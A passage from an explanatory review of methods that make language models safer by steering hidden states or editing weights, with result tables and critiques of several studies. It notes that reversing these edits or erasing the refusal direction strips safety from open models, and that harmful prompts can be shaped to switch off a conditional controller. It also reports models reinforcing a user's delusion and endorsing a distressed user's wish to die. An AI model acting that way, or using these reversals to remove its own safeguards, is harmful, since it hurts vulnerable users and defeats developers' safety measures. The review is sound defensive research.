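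To erase a direction, the software first measures how far a hidden state extends along it, which is called the projection. In the two-number example, shrinking the steering vector to a length of 1 gives (−0.71, 0.71). Multiplying this by the hidden state, number by number, and adding the products gives a projection of about −1.4 for the unsafe average and 1.4 for the safe one. The software then subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. This moves both averages to (2, 2), so later layers can't distinguish them.

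An attacker can erase the refusal direction, and a defender can add to it. Most of the defences below assume that each behaviour has one direction. However, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths.

A basic steering vector pushes every request equally hard, which is also the weakness of adding 2 to the score of "Sorry". Researchers have tried to fix this by changing fewer numbers, using different vectors for different harms, and varying the strength for each request.

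### Changing 5% of the hidden state

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the first of these approaches in *Jailbreak Antidote*. They ran harmless and harmful prompts through each model, recorded the last token's hidden state at several layers, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction at each layer. A few numbers in each direction were large and most were close to zero. The team kept the largest 5%, about 205 numbers in a hidden state of 4,096, and set the rest to zero. When a user sends a request, the software adds a multiple of this trimmed direction to the last token's hidden state.

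Maps of the hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B suggest why steering could work against jailbreaks. Harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at layer 4 but formed separate clusters in deeper layers, where jailbreak versions of harmful requests landed between the two. A jailbreak therefore seems to work partly by making a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model, and steering pushes it back toward the harmful cluster. Shen and colleagues computed the steering direction without using jailbreaks, so their tests on jailbreaks are a fair check of whether it generalises.

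They tested 100 harmful requests with ten attacks on nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The attacks included well-known role-play prompts, automatically generated prompts, and requests reworded in the past tense. They also tested six other defences. They measured utility with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions with the undefended model's, so 50% means equally good. The table gives the average ASR in per cent for seven of the models. The published figures for the other two, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are almost identical to each other for every defence, which looks like a copying error.

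| | No defence | Best of the six other defences | Jailbreak Antidote | AlpacaEval win rate with Jailbreak Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7 | 18.1 | 4.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 11.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 13.4 | 22.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3 | 27.7 | 6.1 | 52.8 |

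The method works very well on some models and only moderately well on others. It stopped nearly all attacks on Llama-3-8B but left 22% of them working on Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model. On two of the seven models, another defence blocked more attacks. Those defences reword or scramble the prompt, though, and the best ones made ordinary answers much worse, with AlpacaEval win rates of only 27% to 36%. AlpacaEval, like MT-Bench, covers ordinary tasks, so a high win rate is weak evidence that a model doesn't over-refuse.

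Steering also combined well with safety training. Qi and colleagues' deeper alignment, which trains a model to recover after starting a harmful response, reduced the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 45.5% to 35.8%. Steering with Jailbreak Antidote alone reduced it to 21.9%, and the two methods together reduced it to 16.4%.

At high strengths, changing every number hurt ordinary answers far more than changing only 5% of them. But keeping more of the vector also makes the total push larger, so comparing the versions at equal strength favours the trimmed one. When Shen and colleagues varied the strength for each version on Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% and changing everything gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and utility, while changing 0.5% was too little to help. Choosing the largest numbers usually worked better than choosing at random, which is decent evidence that safety information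 is concentrated in a small part of the hidden state. The evidence that trimming makes the method safer or more helpful is weaker.

Applying the same vector with a negative strength made models less safe than they were without any defence. Anyone who controls the software running an open model can therefore use the method as an attack.

### A separate vector for each kind of harm

Steering a model toward refusal doesn't suit some products. A character in a crime-themed video game, for example, has to be able to discuss crime. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to steer the model toward a safe answer on the same subject instead. When a test question asks for insults for someone who is pale, the unsteered model lists some, while the steered model suggests telling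 a pale friend to get some sunlight or asking "Are you okay?"

Their method, SafeSteer, uses a separate vector for each category of harm, such as hate speech or terrorism. To build each vector, the team passed unsafe texts from the category and a set of safe texts through the model, averaged the outputs of the attention heads over all tokens, and subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one. They then added a multiple of this vector, such as half, at a single layer, usually layer 14 of 32. They describe this as a change to attention "weights" but also say that the model's weights stay untouched, so the vector is presumably added to the attention output. In some versions, the team discarded the half of the example pairs whose hidden states differed least, because they expected these pairs to add mostly noise.

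The choice of safe examples made a large difference. Ghosh and colleagues first used GPT-4 to write a harmless counterpart to each harmful question. On Llama-2-7B, steering with these matched examples reduced unsafe answers to questions about physical harm from 80% to 55%. When they replaced the counterparts with general instructions on everyday subjects, the rate fell to zero. Unsafe answers about hate and violence fell from 80% to 65% with the matched examples and to zero with the general instructions. Unsafe answers about adult content fell only from 70% to 60% with either set.

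This result is surprising, since matched pairs should isolate safety better. Matched questions may produce hidden states so similar that subtracting them leaves little. Part of the gain may also come from changing the topic, because a vector that contrasts questions about violence with everyday instructions includes the difference in subject.

On Llama-3-8B, both versions cut the rate of unsafe answers to zero in all three categories, from between 80% and 92.5%. But with matched examples, the text became less coherent. A separate model rated coherence on a scale from about 0 to 4, and the scores fell by roughly one point, for example from 2.97 to 1.87 on hate and violence. Muddled text contains few usable instructions, so reaching zero this way is not very impressive. With general instructions, coherence fell by less than half a point in two categories and rose in the third. The percentages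 are consistent with a test of only about 40 questions per category.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared SafeSteer with two earlier steering methods on the chat version of Llama 2. With SafeSteer, 2% to 7.3% of answers were unsafe in three categories, compared with 9.5% to 20.8% for one earlier method and 2% to 31.3% for the other. SafeSteer also scored higher on helpfulness than both methods, and slightly higher than the unsteered model in two of the three categories. However, the helpfulness results are for a steering strength of 0.5 and the safety results for −0.5. Unless the team changed the sign convention between the two tests, these are different settings, and the results don't show that SafeSteer improves safety and keeps answers helpful at the same setting.

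The team concede that SafeSteer is too unreliable to be a product's only safeguard. It sometimes failed on fictional stories and on prompts written as dialogue, which matters because the method is meant for game characters. The team also knew the category of each test question in advance, whereas a product would have to recognise the category before it could choose a vector.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

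Software can use a model's hidden states to recognize harmful requests. If the states for harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, the software can check which cluster a new request is closer to and steer the model only if it is the harmful one. In the two-number example, a rule could apply the steering vector whenever the projection is below zero, which would change the state (3, 1) but not (1, 3).

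Bruce Lee and colleagues developed this idea into conditional activation steering, or CAST, in 2024. Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar compared CAST with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B in *Guiding Giants* (2025). CAST raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to 63.9% on a set of jailbreak prompts, and from 32.0% to 46.0% on toxic requests from the ToxicChat collection. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.9%. CAST was also the fastest of the methods they compared. These figures come from a team that had less reason to find the best settings for CAST than for its own method.

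A rule of this kind either steers or doesn't. Hegazy and colleagues replaced it with a controller, a small neural network that sets the strength for each request. The controller takes the hidden states of the prompt's last token from the final third of the layers. It outputs an overall strength s, and a weight between 0 and 1 for each layer. At layer l, the software then adds

s × wₗ × α × d

where wₗ is the weight for that layer and α is a fixed multiplier, which they set to 2. They trained the controller to output an s of 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for ordinary instructions, and left the language model itself unchanged. If s is 0.9 and the layer weight is 0.5, the software adds 0.9 times the steering vector. If s is 0.05, it adds only 0.05 times the vector, so a harmless request should hardly change.

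Hegazy and colleagues built their steering vector from the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores, rather than from example prompts, as is usual. The matrix has one row for each token. They averaged the rows for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", subtracted the average for agreeable phrases such as "Sure" and "Of course", and scaled the result to a length of 1. Adding this vector at the last layer directly raises the scores of refusal phrases relative to agreeable ones. At earlier layers the effect is less direct, because later layers still process the result.

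On Llama-3.1-8B, the controller raised refusals from 32.0% to 93.0% on ToxicChat, from 12.2% to 78.9% on the jailbreak prompts and from 91.5% to 98.8% on AdvBench. On Mistral-7B, where SafeInfer did poorly, the controller raised refusals on AdvBench from 10.2% to 98.2%.

| Multiplier α | AlpacaEval win rate | Refusals on jailbreak prompts | Refusals on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
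| 1.0 | 49.7% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| 2.0 | 49.8% | 78.9% | 93.0% |
| 3.0 | 45.2% | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| 4.0 | 42.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |

Up to a multiplier of 2, the refusal rate rises steeply and ordinary answers stay about as good as before. Above 2, the refusal rate rises only two or three more percentage points, and ordinary answers get clearly worse.

These refusal rates probably overstate the gain in safety. The test first looks for stock phrases in the reply, the same ones that define the steering vector, and then uses GPT-4o as a second check. A reply that apologised and then helped anyway might count as a refusal. The evidence on over-refusal is also limited, because the controller learned to recognise harmless prompts from ordinary instructions, and AlpacaEval contains similar ones.

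The benefit of the layer weights is also hard to explain, because training scores the controller only on its other output, s. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the layer weights learn indirectly, since both outputs depend on the same hidden layer. But nothing in the training rewards better layer weights, and their average of 0.509 is close to what an untrained output would give. Even so, setting them all to 0.5 reduced refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8%. An effect this large needs an independent check, given that training never scored the weights.

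A controller also gives attackers a new target. If someone writes a harmful prompt whose hidden states resemble those of a harmless one, the controller will output a strength near zero, which switches off the defence. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Capping drift away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for a direction that represents the character a model is playing. Safety training teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but many jailbreaks ask it to play someone else, such as an information broker who deals in insider trading. If the assistant character corresponds to a particular region of the hidden states, software could keep the hidden states within that region.

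To find this region, the team had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions, for 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model removed those that didn't fit the role. The team then averaged the hidden states for each role and for answers in the model's normal character. Subtracting the average over all the roles from the normal average gives a steering vector called the Assistant Axis. Principal component analysis of the roles gave a similar direction in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

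Role-play jailbreaks drew harmful answers from these models 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Adding the Assistant Axis to the hidden states made harmful answers much rarer. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless response. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it proposed boycotts instead of the vandalism and cyberattacks it had proposed without steering.

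Models can also leave the assistant's region without any attack. The team used other language models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 for each type of subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The further a model had moved from the assistant in its first answer, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, although the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

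A constant push would affect even a model that hadn't drifted. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the hidden state's projection on it. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula raises it to exactly τ. Suppose v is (−0.71, 0.71), as in the earlier example, and τ is 1. The hidden state (3, 1) has a projection of −1.4, which is 2.4 below τ, so the software adds 2.4 times v and gets about (1.3, 2.7). The safe state (1, 3) has a projection of 1.4, so it is unchanged. Ordinary steering with a strength of 0.5 would have moved it to (0, 4).

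The team set the threshold using the projections of 912,000 sample answers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off and was close to the average for the model's normal character. Since some normal answers fall below that average, capping probably shifts many of them slightly too. Changing one layer had too little effect, so the team capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the second half of the model.

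Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This reduction is relative to the success rates above, so roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still work. The team chose the layers and threshold using results on these same kinds of test, so capping could perform somewhat worse on new attacks.

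The case studies show a benefit of capping that attack success rates don't measure. In one, a simulated user grew convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. The unmodified model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the team replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen discussed consciousness more cautiously and stopped reinforcing the delusion, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects could easily miss the original replies, because much of the harm came from how the models responded to a vulnerable person.

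These are a handful of conversations, and neither model was a leading system or used extended reasoning. Lu and colleagues say that making capping practical for real products is an open problem.

### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

All of these methods need examples, or at least a list of phrases, to find a direction, but a model may already contain useful directions. In the equation h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + f₅, the feed-forward output f₅ is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current hidden state and contributes a fixed vector multiplied by that number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that its direction is fixed and the context determines its strength.

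Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the hidden state rather than what it responds to. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it made the token "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

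Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for steering open models, using either an agent built on Claude or a simple similarity search. They selected neurons by the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of what they respond to, and what their vectors add to the output. Adding these vectors steered the models about as well as adding vectors that other methods learn from data. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with few labelled examples might therefore get more from using neurons to steer a model than from using them to decide when to steer it.

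Because a neuron's vector is part of the model's weights, an engineer can also make steering permanent by editing those weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something like this in 2026, improving a small Qwen model's mathematics by changing its weights to stop it from repeating itself. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depended on the current hidden state. Training a separate vector to set that strength improved the results further.

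## Can harmful tendencies be subtracted from a model's weights?

Software has to add a steering vector again for every token. A developer can instead change the weights once, and the edited model then runs like any other. It is hard to know which of several billion weights to change, and by how much. One method is to fine-tune a copy of the model until it behaves badly, record how each weight changed, and move the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

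### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated anything a model learns in fine-tuning as a difference between two lists of numbers. If θ is the list of original weights and θ′ the list after fine-tuning, the task vector is

τ = θ′ − θ

and a developer can add any multiple of it to the original:

new weights = θ + λτ

When λ is 1, this gives the fine-tuned model. When λ is negative, the model moves away from what it learned in fine-tuning.

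To test subtraction, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They had each version generate 1,000 texts and used a classifier to count the toxic ones. They also measured each version's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
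| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtraction reduced the number of toxic texts by five-sixths and raised perplexity only slightly. It worked better than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, much as DExperts gained more from its anti-expert than from its expert. The random vector had no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the change and not just from disturbing the weights. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible, eliminated toxic text only because it made the model unusable.

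Researchers only partly understand why subtracting one behaviour leaves others alone. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step along one hardly moves the model along another. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtraction can remove one task while preserving others that are unrelated to it or contradict it, though only for simple yes-or-no classification. Harmful and harmless questions don't fit these conditions well. Explaining how to pick a lock takes much of the same knowledge, and the same willingness to help, as explaining how to fit one, so subtracting the first could damage the second.

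### Subtracting a trimmed harm vector

When the fine-tuned copy is a harm-tuned model, its task vector is a harm vector. Suppose a model had only five weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Harm-tuned model | 0.90 | −0.21 | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.70 |
| Harm vector | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
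| Two largest changes kept | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Original minus half of these | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.25 |

Three of the weights hardly moved during the harmful training, so the developer leaves them alone. The developer shifts the other two from their original values in the direction opposite to the harmful training. Training has never produced this combination of weights. The resulting model may be safer or just damaged, and the developer can only find out by testing it.

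Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to models with 7 billion parameters in *Safety Arithmetic*. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on every question in NicheHazardQA, paired with harmful answers. They subtracted the original weights from the copy's to get the harm vector, kept the 10% of entries with the largest changes, and set the rest to zero. Then they subtracted a multiple of this trimmed vector from the weights of the model they wanted to make safer. They chose 10% because the model's MMLU score fell significantly as they kept more.

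After permanently editing the weights, Safety Arithmetic also steers the model as it generates text. It pairs each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe answer and with a harmful one, runs both versions through the edited model, and records the last token's hidden states at all layers. Principal component analysis of the differences gives the main direction from harmful to safe, called the in-context safety vector. During generation, the software adds a multiple of this vector at every layer and every token, then rescales each hidden state to its original length.

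The table gives the ASR in per cent on all 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. WizardMath and LlamaMath are models fine-tuned for mathematics.

| | Llama 2 | Mistral | WizardMath | LlamaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 19.81 | 60.96 | 79.62 | 56.73 |
| Untrimmed harm vector subtracted | 21.73 | 63.08 | 50.77 | 35.96 |
| Trimmed harm vector subtracted | 12.88 | 39.81 | 51.35 | 20.00 |
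| In-context safety vector alone | 14.62 | 44.23 | 79.62 | 49.81 |
| Safety Arithmetic (trimmed, with safety vector) | 6.15 | 24.23 | 37.69 | 15.58 |

The full method cut Llama 2's unsafe answers from 103 to 32. It cut WizardMath's from 414 to 196, a big improvement that still left the model unsafe.

Subtracting the untrimmed vector made Llama 2 slightly worse, with ten more unsafe answers. That difference could be chance, but Llama 2 got worse on four of the five test sets and Mistral on all five. Hazra and colleagues trim the vector because they consider the smaller changes redundant. If so, subtracting them too should make little difference. It made almost none on WizardMath, but it cancelled the entire benefit on Llama 2 and Mistral. The team did not search for the best settings, so they may have subtracted the untrimmed vector at an unsuitable strength.

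The safety vector's effect also varied by model. Alone, it did not help WizardMath on AdvBench. After the subtraction, it lowered the rate from 51.35% to 37.69% on AdvBench and from 41.21% to 20.00% on HEx-PHI. Perhaps the subtraction gave WizardMath enough of a tendency to refuse for the vector to strengthen. Contrastive decoding seems to have a similar requirement, since it works badly when neither side of the comparison is safe.

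Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 0.469 to 0.456, and Mistral's from 0.620 to 0.601. Each model lost about 5% or 6% of its margin over random guessing, although the study describes this as no degradation. The loss may well be worth accepting.

Hazra and colleagues call the method "training-free", although someone has to train the harm-tuned model. Once a developer has the harm vector, they can subtract it from other models built on the same original without further training. A more serious problem is that NicheHazardQA supplied all the harmful training data and was also one of the five test sets, so Llama 2's fall from 31.55% to 5.69% on that set is weak evidence of how it would do on new questions. Mistral, however, improved less on that set than on any other, from 41.09% to 34.29%, so overlap with the training data does not guarantee a good score.

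SafeInfer, which subtracts at the output instead, did a little better on AdvBench from similar starting points (2.69% for Llama 2 and 21.54% for Mistral), but it requires the harm-tuned model to keep running. With Safety Arithmetic, a developer can delete that model after computing the harm vector.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune open models, and this can make them less safe even when the training data are harmless. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on five ordinary datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and mathematics problems. The original model gave unsafe answers to about 2% of CATQA, their set of 550 harmful questions. Fine-tuning all the weights raised this to 22% on average, and training only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices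 added to frozen weights, raised it to 34%. With LoRA, the programming data caused the largest increase, to 46%.

They reasoned that fine-tuning shifts the weights in a useful direction and also some distance along the harm vector. If so, a developer can cancel the second shift and keep the first. Their method, RESTA, computes

restored weights = θ_f + γ(θ − θ_h)

where θ_f is the fine-tuned model, θ the safe original and θ_h a harm-tuned copy of the original. The part in brackets is the harm vector with its sign reversed, so adding it is the same as subtracting the harm vector. If fine-tuning has moved the model a quarter of the way along the harm vector, a γ of 0.25 brings it back and a γ of 0.5 overshoots. Nobody knows the true distance, so the team used 0.5 throughout.

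A developer might instead compare the safe model with its version before safety training. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this because the same training also makes a model more helpful, so the difference would mix safety with helpfulness. They made the harm-tuned copy with only 100 harmful questions and answers.

In some versions, they also randomly discarded 30% of the changes made by fine-tuning and enlarged the rest to compensate, a technique called DARE. They expected this to leave fewer changes that made the model less safe.

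RESTA with DARE reduced the average rate of unsafe answers across three test sets and the five kinds of fine-tuning from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, RESTA reduced the average from 9.2% to about 1.5%. The models kept most of what they had learned. RESTA without DARE lowered their scores on the fine-tuned tasks by an average of 0.8 percentage points with LoRA and 0.1 with full fine-tuning. The averages for unsafe answers exclude CATQA, the source of the 100 harmful questions, so they are fairer evidence than the NicheHazardQA result for Safety Arithmetic.

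RESTA also casts doubt on some of Safety Arithmetic's results. It found that the unmodified Llama 2 gave unsafe answers 1.51% of the time on 200 questions from AdvBench, while Safety Arithmetic reported a starting rate of 19.81%. Both studies used GPT-4 as the judge, and Soujanya Poria worked on both. As with SafeInfer, some of Safety Arithmetic's improvement may only undo an effect of the test prompt. The case for subtraction is therefore stronger for models that have lost safety in fine-tuning, where both studies found a large problem and a large improvement.

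*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) compared RESTA with its own method, which removes only selected changes. RESTA again made the fine-tuned models safer, but how much ability they lost varied by task, and the paper's own method preserved more ability at similar levels of safety. DARE did not help significantly, alone or combined with RESTA. Researchers have some incentive to find results that favor their own method, but we would expect the loss to vary by task if the harm vector overlaps with some skills more than others.

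A harm vector also contains changes unrelated to harm, such as those that teach the style and length of the training answers. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to cancel some of them. A developer fine-tunes the model once to produce the desired behaviour and once to produce its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. This should cancel the changes common to both. The resulting direction reduced flattery. Before general ability suffered, it often carried over to unfamiliar situations better than a steering vector did. The method requires two fine-tunes instead of one, but both can be small.

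### Writing a steering vector into the weights

Developers can also skip the harm-tuned model and start from a steering vector. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) ran 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests through a model and subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Moving hidden states along this direction makes the later layers process any request more like a harmful one, so the model refuses more. They tried directions from different layers and kept the one that raised refusals most without changing the model's predictions on harmless requests by more than a set amount.

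Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), then makes this push permanent. Each layer has two output matrices, one for the attention heads and one for the feed-forward network, which produce the a₅ and f₅ in h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + f₅. ROSI changes every such matrix W to

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the safety direction scaled to length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α is the steering strength. The product s w̄ᵀ is a matrix the same size as W. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of s times the j-th number of w̄. The matrix is called "rank-one" because every column is a multiple of s.

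The table shows ROSI's effect on four safety-trained models and on Dolphin, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers fine-tuned to ignore safety. All figures are percentages, given before and after the edit.

| | Harmful questions refused | Jailbreaks that worked (WildJailbreak) | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 14.8 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
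| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 89.4 → 44.6 | 99.6 → 97.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 91.8 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.4 |
| Dolphin 8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 94.0 → 82.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 percentage points on any model. However, the smallest Qwen model stopped following about 7% of ordinary instructions, none of which sounded dangerous.

ROSI made Dolphin refuse every plainly harmful question, but more than four in five jailbreaks still worked. Abu Shairah and colleagues say that ROSI is not a standalone defence against jailbreaks and recommend combining it with other safeguards.

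Dolphin also needed an extra step. The method strengthens a model's tendency to refuse, but models like Dolphin show so little sign of refusing that the difference between harmful and harmless requests may not be a safety direction. The team therefore added a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests, computed the direction, and removed the prompt before testing. When the team skipped this step, three of the four Dolphin models they tried refused less often after the edit than before it.

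The same kind of edit, reversed, can remove safety from open models.

### Why a rank-one edit is a form of steering

Let x be the numbers that enter an output matrix W for some token. The original layer adds Wx to the hidden state. After the edit, it adds

W′x = Wx + α(w̄ · x)s

where w̄ · x is a single number, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The second term is a steering vector: its direction is always s, and its strength, α(w̄ · x), depends on the input.

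For example, suppose a matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 4), so w̄ is (1, 2), and suppose s is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5. If x is (1, 1), the original output is (2, 4), w̄ · x is 3, and the edit adds 0.5 × 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). If x is (1, −1), the original output is (2, −4), w̄ · x is −1, and the edit adds (−0.3, −0.4).

In the second case the edit pushes away from safety. w̄ is the average row, so w̄ · x is the average of the numbers in the layer's original output, and the formula doesn't keep that average positive. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by what it does to an average input. The formula evidently works on most of the requests they tested, but a vector chosen to respond to harmful requests might do better than an average of rows.

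Some evidence for this comes from outside safety. Wang and colleagues improved GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model by training the vector that sets the edit's strength, which plays the part of w̄. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper describes this as a language model editing weights "natively". According to Wang and colleagues, Astra instead followed the usual recipe for steering. It generated short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed the direction that separated them, and built this direction into some of the feed-forward output matrices. The made-up examples worked substantially better than Qwen's own repetitive answers.

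In some cases the strength hardly varies. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained a small number of weights in the same Qwen model to stop the repetition. The training concentrated on weights that read from nearly constant entries of the hidden state. An edit that responds only to a number that is always about 5 makes about the same change every time. Accordingly, adding three fixed steering vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those entries.

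Removing repetition only exposed an ability the Qwen model already had. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of the model's original answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. ROSI's difficulty with Dolphin looks similar.

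A single steering vector can reproduce only some weight changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified kind of attention, that a rank-one change to an output matrix, or to the value matrices that supply its input, always shifts hidden states along one fixed direction. But a rank-one change to the query or key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, shifts hidden states in directions that depend on the context, so no single steering vector can reproduce it. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that weight changes and steering are equivalent only to first order, so the match is good for small changes but can break down for large ones. The harm vectors in Safety Arithmetic and RESTA change many matrices in many directions at once, so they can have effects that one steering vector cannot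 reproduce.

### Finding the weights that matter for safety

Trimming a harm vector by size keeps the largest weight changes, on the assumption that they matter most. Other results suggest that the location of the changes matters too. Hazra and colleagues found that using ROME to edit a single fact in Llama 2, even a harmless one, raised the model's attack success rate on AdvBench from 19.81% to 25.19%. They then subtracted the trimmed harm vector only in the edited layer and its two neighbours, and added the in-context safety vector as usual. The rate fell to 5.96%, about as low as when they subtracted the harm vector throughout the unedited model, and on the other four test sets it fell lower. Keeping a tenth of the changes in 3 of 32 layers alters roughly 1% of the weights across all the layers.

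ROSI had to cover more of the model. Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it to a widening block of layers around the one that supplied the safety direction. Refusals rose until the block covered 30% to 40% of the layers and then levelled off. Choosing the same number of layers at random gave much less consistent results, although Yi 6B refused every harmful question when ROSI was applied to one random half of its layers.

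In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter affects safety instead of relying on the size of its change. In ordinary models, many of the important parameters were in the value matrices and in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, they were in the feed-forward networks of the late layers. A method that picks layers by their position in Llama 2 may therefore fail on a model with a different design.

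Their team used the estimates in two ways. Updating 1% of the weights for 100 training steps cut the attack success rates of models without safety training by more than 50%. In models that were already safe, they protected the important weights during 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and safety fell by no more than 1%. A company that does its own fine-tuning could use the second approach to avoid the damage that RESTA repairs. Someone who downloads a model after another developer has fine-tuned it can only try to repair the damage.

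## What can a small trained add-on do?

A developer can also keep the original weights fixed and train only a small number of added parameters. If these parameters make the model refuse harmful requests, they act as a safety feature stored in a separate file.

### How a LoRA adapter works

Most add-ons of this kind use low-rank adaptation, the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices instead: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so the model can use

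W′ = W + BA

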